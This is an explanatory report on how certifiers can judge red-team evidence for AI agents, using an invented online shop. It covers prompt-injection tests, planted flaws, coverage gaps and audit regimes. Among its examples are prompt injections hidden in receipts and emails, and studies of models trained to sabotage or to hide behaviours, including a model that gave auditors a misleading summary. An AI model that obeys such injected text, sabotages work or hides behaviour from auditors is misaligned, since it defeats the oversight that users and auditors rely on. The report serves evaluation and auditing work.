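These attackers had large computing budgets, and some could see a defence's internal confidence scores, which the shop's customers can't. The 96% therefore doesn't predict how often fraud will succeed. But a certifier can't treat a low failure rate on a fixed list as evidence that an agent would resist a determined attacker.

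The certifier also needs to know how much the attackers adapted their attacks. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) clearly states that its adaptive attackers could query the defended agent for up to 10 rounds and see its responses. In a separate test, attackers could only reuse attacks they had developed against another agent.

### What to ask the tester for

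| Information | Why the certifier needs it |
|---|---|
| Attempts and working hours for each target behaviour | A large total may include very few attempts at the most damaging behaviour |
| The attackers' experience | In the later Gray Swan competition, 50 of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity |
| Attack tools, with versions and settings | An automated attacker may be weak or unreliable |
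| The source of the attacks | Attacks that worked on weak models may not work on a strong one |
| What attackers could see, and how often they revised an attack | A fixed list doesn't show how the agent handles an adaptive attacker |
| The date and cause of each failure | The certifier can see whether testers were still finding new weaknesses when they stopped |

Hours alone can be a misleading measure of effort, since a tester can spend a week running a useless script. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests better measures, including the number of distinct, confirmed weaknesses found per hour and how much they differ from known ones.

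Automated attackers also need repeated runs. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 attacks by AI models on a system with known holes. The model it recommends as most reliable fully compromised the system 85% of the time. A tester who ran that model once would have had about a 15% chance of missing at least part of the problem.

Small details of the set-up can also weaken an attack. In *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026), adding a file of defensive instructions to a coding agent's workspace reduced the attack success rate from 25.7% to 10.2%. If the live product has no such file, the lower figure is misleading. The study also recommends reporting separately how often the agent reached the malicious instruction and how often it obeyed. If a tester hides an instruction on page nine of a receipt and the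 shop's agent reads only page one, the agent passes the test, but the result doesn't show whether it would have obeyed.

### The curve of new failures

A certifier can plot the number of distinct weaknesses found, counting each once, against the number of attempts. If the curve is still climbing when testing ends, the testers probably stopped too early. In the later Gray Swan competition, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, but that count included many uses of similar attacks, so it doesn't show that participants kept finding new weaknesses.

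*An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies an old statistical method to software defects. If s defects appear exactly once among n reports, then s ÷ n estimates the chance that the next report will reveal a new defect.

Suppose the shop's 31 prompt-injection failures come from 12 distinct weaknesses, five of which appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next failure would reveal a new weakness is 5 ÷ 31, or about 16%. If only one weakness had appeared once, the estimate would be about 3%.

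The estimate is an upper bound only on average. In one of the paper's simulations with 25 reports, it was at least as high as the true value 53% of the time. The method also assumes the reports come from ordinary users. With a red team's reports, it can only estimate what the same people would find next with the same methods. A flat curve may mean the agent has few weaknesses left or the testers have run out of ideas. The certifier can bring in a new attacker to see whether the curve rises again.

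### Planting flaws to test the testers

A planted flaw is a weakness that someone puts into a system on purpose to see whether the testers find it. For the shop, the certifier could have an engineer outside the test team plant 20 flaws across several copies of the agent. One copy might apply the $200 limit to each payment instead of the customer's total, and another might accept an order number as proof of identity. The engineer confirms that each flaw can be exploited, and the testers then attack the copies with their usual tools and time limits. The testers should also receive some unaltered copies, so the certifier can see how often they report flaws that don't exist.

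If the testers find 14 of the 20 planted flaws, their detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 85%. Finding 70 of 100 would narrow the interval to about 60% to 78%, but few certifiers would have the resources to plant 100 flaws.

The detection rate gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses the testers missed in the real agent. If they found 12 real weaknesses and their detection rate is 70%, the agent has about 17 (12 ÷ 0.7), so they missed about five. Given the 95% range for the detection rate, they could have missed anywhere from two to 13. This estimate works only if real weaknesses are as easy to find as planted ones.

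AI researchers have tried the method on auditors who look for hidden behaviour in models. These trials don't test commercial red teams, but they show how much the detection rate can vary:

- Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an automated red-teaming agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*, it struggled with behaviours that were subtle or hard to trigger.
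- Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The saboteurs had no training in hiding their behaviour, and three out of three is compatible with a detection rate as low as 37%.
- Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, found that human auditors with AI assistance fully identified planted flaws in research records in only 17% of opportunities.

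For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI investigator try to identify the behaviour. The average detection rate was 51% for models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions and had weaker training against confessing it, but 22% for models that had learned it from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. The list of behaviours was the same for both groups, so a certifier could get a very different detection rate just by planting the flaws another way.

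The rate also varied by behaviour. With ordinary chat access, the investigator identified a model's hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but its tendency to agree with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. With summaries from another auditing tool, it identified them in 37 and 41 runs respectively. A single detection rate for a team would hide such differences, so the certifier should plant several kinds of flaws and report the results for each kind.

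### Do planted flaws resemble real ones?

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrowly training a model to add one behaviour can leave clearer traces than a problem that arises by itself. *OpenAnt* (2026) cites similar evidence from ordinary software, where AI tools were substantially worse at finding realistic flaws than those in synthetic benchmarks. If the shop's testers find 70% of the planted flaws, they could still find a much smaller share of the real ones.

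The certifier could use real flaws instead. *AgentXploit* (2026) includes a benchmark of 72 publicly disclosed security flaws in AI agent software, each in a working copy of the vulnerable version. But an AI attacker may have seen public flaws in training and could recognise them without having to find them.

Flaws that the vendor found and fixed privately avoid both problems, provided the current testers don't know about them. For example, the shop could restore an old version of its refund tool in a test copy. But somebody has already found these flaws, so they may still be easier to find than the ones nobody has found. The certifier should also schedule the exercise unannounced during normal testing, because testers who know someone is measuring their detection rate may try harder than they did on the original batch.

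## Do the tests cover the risks that matter?

A red team could find every flaw planted in the online shop's refund tool without testing the address-change tool, which none of the batch's 14 risk categories covers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the main aim of red-teaming as coverage, a comprehensive view of everything harmful a system might do. Nobody has a complete list of possible failures, so a certifier can only measure coverage against lists that people have written.

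### Comparing three lists

The certifier needs lists of the risks in the taxonomy (the classification of what could go wrong), the live product's capabilities, and the tests that were run. The invented entries below show what comparing these lists can reveal.

| What the live agent can do | Risk in the taxonomy | Tests | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay refunds | Unauthorised refunds | 420 | The lists match |
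| Change delivery addresses | None | 0 | Add the risk and test it |
| Read product reviews | Prompt injection | 610, none using a review | The category is full, but this route is untested |
| Nothing (the shop removed its gift-card tool) | Gift-card fraud | 150 | The passes say nothing about the live agent |

The list of capabilities needs the most care, because a tool missing from it will probably be missing from the other two. A useful template is AIUC's description of a system boundary, which includes data sources, memory, tools, permissions, other agents, human approval points, and limits on money and volume. The certifier can export the tool settings from the live agent and compare them with the tools in a month of its logs.

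AIUC also suggests measuring an agent's exposure, for example by the largest transaction it can make and the number of records it can reach. These figures can help the certifier decide which gaps to fill first.

### Full categories and empty combinations

Suppose the shop's agent has eight tools and works in ten languages. With 14 risks, there are 14 × 8 × 10 = 1,120 combinations of risk, tool and language, or cells. If the tester spread the 5,835 tests evenly, each cell would get about five. By the clean-sample rule, five tests with no failures rule out only failure rates above 45%.

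Real batches are unlikely to be that even. If 90% of the tests are in English, about 583 are left for the 1,008 cells in the other nine languages, so at least 425 of those cells are empty. The batch could still include hundreds of tests for every risk, and dozens for every tool and language, but none in which a Portuguese speaker tries to get an unauthorised refund. Distinguishing four kinds of user, such as a customer and someone calling on a customer's behalf, would raise the total to 4,480 cells.

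The same question applies to a real certificate. According to Harvey's *The First Certified AI Agents in Legal* (2026), AIUC-1's taxonomy has 86 risk categories and 73 attack categories, and the company's legal AI went through more than 3,000 tests. Those categories form 6,278 risk-attack pairs, so if each test covered one pair, 3,000 tests would cover less than half of them. Some pairs may make no sense and some tests may cover several, but the announcement doesn't give the distribution of tests across pairs.

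The usual compromise is pairwise coverage, in which every pair of values appears together in at least one test. The shop's grid has 112 pairs of risk and tool, 140 of risk and language, and 80 of tool and language. Each test covers only one pair of risk and language, so covering all 140 takes at least 140 tests. If the tester rotates the eight tools through them, the same 140 tests also cover all the other pairs. The tester could then run each test about 41 times, which helps because the agent's behaviour varies between runs.

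But those 140 tests fill only one cell in eight, so they could easily miss a weakness that appears only with one combination of risk, tool and language. The certifier can therefore ask for pairwise coverage overall, plus tests of every combination where a failure would do the most damage. For unauthorised refunds through the refund tool, that means ten cells, one per language. Dividing the 420 refund tests evenly would give each cell 42. If none of the 42 failed, the certifier could rule out a failure rate above 6.9% for that language.

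*ASTRAL* (2025), a method for generating safety tests, uses a similar grid of risk categories, writing styles and persuasion techniques, and selects a representative subset of the combinations. *RACC* (2026) instead measures pairwise coverage of safety concepts inside the model, so a certifier would need access to the model's internal activity to use it.

### What existing agent tests miss

Combinations of steps matter even without an attacker. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to reply to an invoice email and use the payment link in it. The agent replied to the right email but took the link from a different, possibly malicious one.

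To look for such gaps, the researchers had a language model list realistic sequences of tool calls, work out how each could go wrong, and write test cases with varied users. To decide which cases were new, they extracted short safety rules from each of three existing test collections, choosing rules that prevented the failures in that collection. They added these rules to the agent's instructions one at a time, and counted a new case as uncovered if the agent still behaved unsafely after the last rule was added.

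Across 12 environments and three older models, 5.6% to 78% of the generated cases were uncovered, with an average of about 31%. For GPT-5, tested on five environments from one collection, the range was 6.6% to 13.4%.

These are shares of the cases the researchers generated, not of all unsafe behaviour, so they don't show that existing tests miss 31% of the risks. They also depend on how well the agent follows rules, because the method counts a gap in the tests when an agent ignores a rule that covers the case. That may partly explain why GPT-5 did so much better than the weaker models. The results are still good evidence that an agent can be safe on every case in a collection and unsafe with the same tools in a slightly different situation.

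### Near-duplicate tests

Near-duplicates also make a cell look better covered than it is, as with the refund scripts that each have ten wordings.

Testers often have good reasons to write variants of a test. *CART* (2026), an automated red-teaming method, first scans each risk category once and can then retest a weakness with a different wording, language, role or format. Retesting shows how far the weakness extends, but the tester should report the variants as one group.

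If the tester hasn't labelled the groups, the certifier has several ways to find them:

- **Comparing the text** finds copies in which only a name or an amount has changed. But requests for $190 and $210 look almost identical and test opposite sides of the shop's $200 limit, while two very different stories may exploit the same weakness. Chen and colleagues consider similarity of meaning an unreliable guide for this reason.
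- **Comparing the structure** means labelling each test with its attack technique, the tool involved and the customer's situation. Tests with the same three labels are probably variants.
- **Comparing the fixes** works for failures. If one added rule stops 20 of the 31 prompt-injection failures, those 20 probably share a weakness. This is the idea behind Chen and colleagues' method, but it can't sort passes, which have nothing to fix.

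A certifier can estimate the number of distinct tests without sorting the whole batch. It draws tests at random, finds the size of each one's group of near-duplicates, and averages 1 ÷ group size. Suppose 40 of 100 sampled tests have no near-duplicates and 60 belong to groups of ten. The average is (40 × 1 + 60 × 0.1) ÷ 100, or 0.46, so the 5,835 tests would contain about 2,700 distinct ones. Harvey calls its 3,000 tests "unique" but doesn't explain what makes a test unique.

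### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

Once the near-duplicates are grouped, the failures themselves give a clue about what the tests have missed. Suppose the shop's 28 recorded hallucinations are all genuine and fall into eight types:

| Type of hallucination (invented) | Failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong delivery date | 11 |
| Made-up returns rule | 7 |
| Wrong stock level | 4 |
| Wrong size advice | 2 |
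| Made-up discount code | 1 |
| Made-up warranty | 1 |
| False claim about an allergy | 1 |
| Wrong shop address | 1 |

The Good–Turing estimate, the method used earlier for the prompt-injection failures, divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of failures. Here it gives a 4 ÷ 28, or about 14%, chance that the next failure is of a new type. This works because four of the 28 failures are the only ones of their type. If the failures arrived in random order, the last one had a 4 in 28 chance of being one of those four, and so of being a new type when it arrived. The chance for the next failure is slightly lower on average, by at most 1 ÷ 28.

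The estimate is very uncertain with so few failures. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee that holds for any mix of types. With n failures, the error is at most the following, with probability 1 − γ:

1 ÷ n + 2.42 × √(ln(4 ÷ γ) ÷ n)

For 28 failures and 95% confidence (γ = 0.05), the error bound is 99 percentage points, which guarantees almost nothing. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 2,600 failures. The bound covers the worst case, so the actual error will usually be much smaller. However, *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) warns that the method has "extremely high variance".

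The method assumes that failures are independent, but near-duplicate tests violate this. If the tester ran every script in ten wordings and all ten failed together, no type of failure would appear exactly once, and the estimate would be 0% however much the tests had missed. The method also assumes that the next failure will come from the same mix as the others, which is no longer true when the testers change or real customers start using the system.

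The result also depends on who defines the types. If a reviewer put the four single failures into one type called "other made-up facts", the estimate would drop from 14% to 0%. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) cites three collections of language-model errors, with roughly 10,000 to 300,000 errors each, that people divided into only 8 to 20 named types. With types that broad, almost no failure will seem to be of a new type. The paper proposes drawing random subsets of the failures and plotting the number of types against the number of failures. A certifier who does this should settle the definitions beforehand.

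Even a reliable estimate would not measure how many unseen types there are or how much harm they could do. It also applies only to the kinds of test in the batch. The shop's Good–Turing estimate could be zero even if its agent sends parcels to thieves, because no test tried to change an address.

### Who decides what is in scope

The vendor has a lot of influence over all three lists. Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the vendor chooses which agent, tools, data flows and deployment context to submit. The shop could submit its English chat agent and leave out the phone version, which handles the same refunds in ten languages. The certificate would be accurate, but a buyer might assume it covered both.

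The July 2026 text of AIUC-1 also has the vendor write a risk taxonomy based on the system's capabilities and context. Outside testers use it to decide which additional high-risk outputs to test, so a risk that the vendor overlooks may go untested. AIUC's own taxonomy provides some protection if it includes the risk the vendor missed.

Some requirements can be met without a test or even a safeguard. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some controls in the safety and society domains. Under the July text, a vendor may "implement or document" guardrails against cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The requirements to flag high-risk outputs for human review and to let users intervene are optional. Human approval for sensitive tool calls, which the shop relies on for refunds above $200, is a supplemental control. A certifier should therefore record whether each risk was tested,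 covered only by documents or left out.

### What developers and outside evaluators leave out

Vendors also build on models whose developers test some risks much more than others. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 release reports from developers and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders, for coverage of seven subjects, including bias, privacy, unequal performance and environmental cost. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it was declining for bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more thoroughly, but only developers can report authoritatively on things like the origin of training data. In interviews, developers said they gave such disclosures low priority unless the disclosures helped with product adoption or compliance.

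The study measured what developers published, so it may have missed tests they ran but didn't publish. It also left out joint evaluations with organisations such as METR, because those concern other risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders with access to non-public information concentrate on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and on deception. It found no explicit outside assessment of an AI company's safety culture.

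Public benchmarks contain few questions about the most severe risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) sorted benchmark questions by the four main risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Harmful manipulation accounted for 88.2% of the coverage, almost entirely because of questions about hallucination and bias. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks accounted for 1.7%, cyberattacks for 0.8% and loss of control for 0.4%. Question counts don't measure quality well, since a few difficult cyber tests may provide more evidence than thousands of quiz questions. But a vendor who cites many public benchmark results may have almost no evidence about the most severe risks.

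*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) rates benchmark coverage as high for privacy, memory and interactions between agents, but low for risks from the agent's environment and the wider ecosystem. Most of the 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) test predefined risks with predefined triggers. Some problems may appear only in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives reliance on outdated information as an example. The shop's agent could pass every test in May and quote an expired returns policy in December.

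*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) blames gaps in test coverage on commercial incentives, arguing that developers design tests to confirm that a product is ready for launch rather than to find as many failures as possible. The interviews in Reuel and colleagues' study fit this explanation, but some gaps have simpler causes, such as the difficulty of testing an agent's whole environment.

### A common test list or a tailored one?

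If every vendor takes the same tests under the same conditions, a buyer can compare agents from two vendors, and a certifier can compare this quarter's results with last quarter's. A shared list of tests also prevents a vendor from leaving out an awkward risk. But vendors can prepare for tests they know in advance, and a list that suits every product will omit risks specific to one product.

Kennedy and colleagues repeat a criticism that popular risk taxonomies are too general to use directly, because each product has its own users and norms. They describe a US pilot exercise in which 457 people enrolled to attack AI systems in three settings. One task was to make a film and television guide reveal spoilers. That is an obvious failure for such a product, though a general safety benchmark would hardly count it as one. With tailored tests, however, a 98% pass rate on one vendor's list can't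 be compared with 95% on another's.

AIUC-1 combines set categories with tests for the risks in the vendor's own taxonomy. The set categories cover harmful outputs, such as offensive content and high-risk advice, and out-of-scope outputs. Testers can still tailor these categories, because they define the scope and methods using risk classifications and industry benchmarks. Harvey writes that AIUC updates the standard every quarter, which keeps it current but makes results from different quarters harder to compare.

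A certifier can keep both advantages by reporting the results separately. For the shop, it might run 2,000 common tests that stay the same for a year and use the rest to cover the agent's own tools, languages and rules. Only the pass rate on the common tests would be suitable for comparing vendors.

Some testers should work without a list of risks. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) argues that finding the relevant risks requires impartial investigations of unlimited scope. A certifier could give a few people the live agent's full set of tools for several days without showing them the taxonomy. If they soon find a way to redirect a parcel, and the taxonomy doesn't include address changes, the certifier can add them before the next round of tests.

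## Who may rely on whose tests, and who checks the checker?

A certifier that re-graded samples, re-ran attacks, planted flaws and looked for missing risks on every product would need far more than the four to eight weeks of a typical first AIUC-1 certification, so it has to accept some of the testing on trust. Laboratories, product certifiers and financial auditors have had the same problem for decades, and have written rules for when one body may use another's work and who is responsible if that work is wrong.

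### How other industries use somebody else's tests

To be accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, a laboratory must show an outside body that its staff are competent, its methods are valid and it knows how uncertain its results are. Accreditation covers particular kinds of test, so accreditation to measure lead in toys doesn't cover electrical safety tests. Under similar rules, the online shop's tester would have to measure how often its grader misses failures and raises false alarms on transcripts like the shop's before reporting a 98.0% pass rate.

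A second standard, ISO/IEC 17065, applies to bodies that certify products. A certifier may use test results from before the vendor applied for certification only if it takes responsibility for them and satisfies itself that the tester was competent. It may use the vendor's own laboratory if it can show why the results deserve confidence. Someone who took no part in the evaluation must make the final certification decision. AIUC-1's text is weaker on when to trust a tester's results. It has the vendor keep records of an outside tester's qualifications and independence, but a well-qualified tester can still use a bad grader.

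Accredited laboratories also have to compare their results with those of other laboratories where they can, often through proficiency testing. An organiser sends every laboratory the same samples without revealing the answers, and scores each result by its distance from a reference value:

z = (laboratory's result − reference value) ÷ standard deviation set for the exercise

Scores between −2 and 2 are normally acceptable, while a score of 3 or more in either direction means that something is wrong.

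For AI safety tests, the samples could be 200 transcripts, 40 of which contain failures according to careful reviewers. If the standard deviation is three, a tester that records 31 failures scores −3. But a tester that catches 28 failures and raises 12 false alarms records 40 in total, which gives it a perfect score of 0. The organiser should therefore score missed failures and false alarms separately. The government institutes' joint exercises came fairly close to this method, but each institute graded only its own languages.

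Financial auditors use specialists, such as actuaries and property valuers, for work they can't do themselves. They also use the work of a client's internal auditors. How much they have to check depends on whom the other person works for.

| Whose work the auditor uses | What the auditor has to do | Equivalent for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| A specialist the auditor hired | Assess the specialist's competence and objectivity, agree the scope, and evaluate the methods and findings | A red-teaming firm hired by the certifier |
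| A specialist the client hired | Make similar checks, test the client's data, and do more if the client could influence the specialist | A red-teaming firm hired by the vendor |
| The client's internal auditors | Assess their competence and objectivity, repeat some of their work, and keep the important judgements | The vendor's own testing team |

In all three cases, the auditor alone is responsible for the opinion. A certifier under the same rule could not excuse a wrong certificate by blaming the tester.

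### The EU rule for unsatisfactory tests

The EU's AI Act is more specific about what a checker must do when it doubts the vendor's tests. The checker is a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products before they go on sale. Under Annex VII, it can require the vendor to supply more evidence or run more tests. If the vendor's tests don't satisfy it, the notified body must itself carry out adequate tests, "as appropriate". It can also get access to the trained model and its parameters, but only after exhausting other reasonable ways of checking.

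This prevents a notified body from recording its doubts and approving the product anyway. But the Act doesn't define a satisfactory test, and a notified body that never reads the transcripts closely will rarely find them unsatisfactory.

The rule is also narrow. Among the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, only biometric systems can require a notified body, and even their vendors can assess themselves if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications. For the other listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, vendors always assess themselves. As adopted in 2024, the Act also applies the rule on further tests to AI in products that already need outside approval under other EU laws, such as many medical devices. The shop's refund agent belongs to neither group, so no notified body would examine it.

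The Act originally set these requirements to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for the products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. A vendor planning around the rule will need to check which dates are in force.

### Reviewing a frontier developer's own tests

Developers of frontier models have no equivalent duty to submit to a dissatisfied checker, but some invite outsiders to review their tests. The Frontier Model Forum divides these confirmatory assessments into three kinds, each of which would reveal different problems in the shop's batch.

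In replication testing, the reviewer reruns some of the developer's tests. Reviewers usually focus on results that are surprising, critical or close to a threshold. Rerunning tests can reveal mistakes in how the developer ran them, or results that depend on a small detail of the prompt. But a reviewer who copies the shop's scoring method will also copy its mistake about the $200 limit, and pass the coat test again.

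A methodology review examines the design of the tests without running them. The reviewer would have a good chance of noticing that the grader's prompt gives the limit as "$200 per refund", but would not notice a software fault that removed the tool calls from some transcripts. The Forum acknowledges that this kind of review can't catch errors that appear only during testing. The review is most useful early, while the developer can still change the tests.

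A holistic review follows the argument from the results to the conclusion. The reviewer might ask why refusing 414 blunt requests for money shows that the agent can resist a patient fraudster. The Forum lists common faults in such arguments, including treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. The method's weakness is that the reviewer works from documents, which describe how the developer meant the system to work.

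A certifier would need at least the first two methods to check the shop, along with its own re-grading. The Forum's members are the developers whose work is under review, and they present these methods as current and emerging practices, not as requirements.

### What real reviews have changed

Several reviews by METR show what checking another organization's tests can achieve. In 2025, OpenAI was preparing to release the weights of its gpt-oss models, which would let anyone retrain them. METR and other outside experts reviewed OpenAI's method for testing how dangerous the models could become if retrained to cause harm. OpenAI changed some of its tests in response and published both the recommendations it adopted and those it declined.

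The same year, METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would sabotage people's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of Anthropic's argument for that conclusion.

METR's 2026 investigation at OpenAI expanded the available evidence, because OpenAI supplied most of the transcripts only after METR had checked whether the first set was complete.

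These three reviews, all by METR, show that a review can be useful without overturning the developer's conclusion. Three reviews by one organisation aren't enough to show how often confirmatory work finds a serious problem. In each case, METR depended on the developer for access to non-public information.

### Four levels of assurance

A reader who sees "independently audited" can't tell how much the auditor was able to verify. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear.

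| Level | Status | How far the auditor can go |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline for frontier AI | Relies heavily on information from the company, and mainly assesses a particular system |
| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers | Has more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks more at the company as a whole |
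| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | Takes fewer of the company's claims for granted and assesses the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | Can rule out significant deception by the company |

Auditors should get more access as the level and scope of the audit increase. This can include access to the model's internals, the training process, records of how the company used its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff.

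Some of this information is too sensitive for the developer to hand over. The paper suggests showing it to a few members of the audit team on the developer's premises, or having an AI model summarise it for them. The second option needs care because auditors who can't see the original can't catch a misleading summary like the one METR got from GPT-5.6 Sol.

The levels are for audits of frontier developers, but the question of whether the auditor would have noticed if the company had lied also applies to certificates on shopping agents. A certifier who receives only the shop's 5,835 transcripts probably wouldn't notice a lie. Also having the model provider's usage records and re-running some of the tests would give the certifier a much better chance.

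The paper recommends that auditors attach conditions to their findings and that the findings expire automatically when those conditions no longer hold. The shop's certificate would then expire if the shop switched to a new model or added a tool, without anyone having to decide that the change was important.

Some of the paper's many contributors have a commercial interest in its recommendations. Two work for AIUC and others work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, though being named on the paper doesn't imply that they endorse all of it. These organisations would probably gain business from the proposals to require audits in government purchasing and to clarify insurance cover for AI. That is a reason to examine the proposals carefully, but the levels would also make it easier to spot a superficial audit by one of these organisations.

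### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the largest developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to hire auditors. "Super Intelligence" in the title refers to AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord with four layers of checking. The company sets up controls on its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team then checks that the controls work. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although President Trump called it morally binding.

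It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

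The auditors are also due a month before the minimum standards, so a company may have to hire an auditor before it has settled what the auditor will check. If the auditor then helps write the standards, it will later assess its own work.

The auditor's job is unclear. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Stan interprets this to mean that the internal team does the monitoring. If the auditor also monitors the models, its monitoring becomes one of the controls whose effectiveness it is supposed to judge.

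Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes the more basic criticism that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to make the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods and independent quality reviews.

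Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and audits vendors for AIUC-1. Stricter qualification rules would probably help her firm compete with unaccredited firms. Her description of the gap doesn't depend on that interest, and neither Mascellino nor Stan reports any definition that would fill it. Her interest matters more for the remedy. Accreditation can show that a firm follows an orderly process, but METR found the gap in OpenAI's transcripts through technical skill and suspicion. Desai herself writes that neither assurance professionals nor technical evaluators are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

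### The UK roadmap and the AICPA offering

The British government has tried to build the AI assurance profession gradually. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, with a gross value added of about £1.01 billion in 2024. Firms that specialise in independent assurance were a fairly small part of that market. The department planned to start with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills assessors need, as a basis for professional certification later. The government that published the roadmap has since left office, so these plans aren't necessarily current policy.

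In the US, the accountants' body AICPA is adding AI tests to an existing service through a joint offering with AIUC, which combines AIUC-1 certification with a SOC 2 examination. In a SOC 2 examination, a licensed independent accountant assesses a company's controls over its information systems (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). AICPA announced the offering and opened a consultation on changes to the SOC 2 criteria in October 2026.

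For the shop, the accountant might check who can change the agent's refund limit and whether the company records each change. AIUC would test whether the agent obeys the limit. A buyer can't assume that the accountant has confirmed AIUC's verdicts, because the shop's controls can pass the accountant's examination without anyone re-grading a transcript.

Bramwell reports that the partners call their offering the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. How independent the review is depends largely on AIUC.

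### When the certifier also sells insurance

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. If it tests strictly, it can lose a customer in two of those businesses. Schellman says that AIUC's team helps vendors find and close gaps before certification. Desai's own article warns that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the evaluator helped design the controls under review. ISO/IEC 17065 forbids certifiers from consulting for clients on the products they certify, although they may explain their findings.

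AIUC replies that it bears losses on the agents it certifies, so its own mistakes cost it money. This argument has a precedent in the 1890s, when American fire insurers supported the early work of Underwriters Laboratories because they wanted to know which electrical equipment could start fires in the buildings they insured. An insurer also learns about real failures from its customers' claims, whereas most certifiers never hear what happens after they issue a certificate.

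How well this works depends on how much of the loss AIUC keeps. To use invented figures, suppose a client brings AIUC $60,000 a year in income, and passing its weak agent adds $100,000 to the expected claims. If AIUC bears all the extra claims, it loses $40,000 by passing the agent. If other insurers take 80% of the losses, the extra claims cost AIUC only $20,000, and it gains $40,000. With these figures, passing the agent is unprofitable only if AIUC keeps more than 60% of the losses.

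Even an insurer that bears every loss can cover a bad agent by charging a higher premium. AIUC could know that the shop's agent really fails 7% of the tests, set the premium accordingly and still issue the certificate. A buyer who sees only the certificate wouldn't know the failure rate. Publishing the premium, or at least a risk grade based on it, would give buyers some idea of the risk.

Insurance also covers only certain losses. If the agent reveals a customer's address to a violent former partner, the harm may be far greater than any claim. And a vendor can hold a certificate without buying a policy, in which case AIUC faces no insured loss.

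AIUC's reply is therefore a reasonable argument that it wants to know how risky an agent is, but a weaker one that it will tell everyone else. A buyer should ask how much of any loss AIUC bears itself, what the policy excludes and whether AIUC has ever refused a certificate.

### Who pays the auditor

Most other auditors have a simpler version of the same conflict, because the company they audit chooses and pays them. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a two-year field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues published in 2013. Under the usual system, factories hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher.

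For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors became about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied with the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. A pollution reading is also easier to repeat than a judgement about whether advice is harmful. But a certification scheme could copy most of the design. Vendors could pay into a common fund, the scheme could assign each batch to a tester at random, and a second firm could re-grade a sample of the transcripts.

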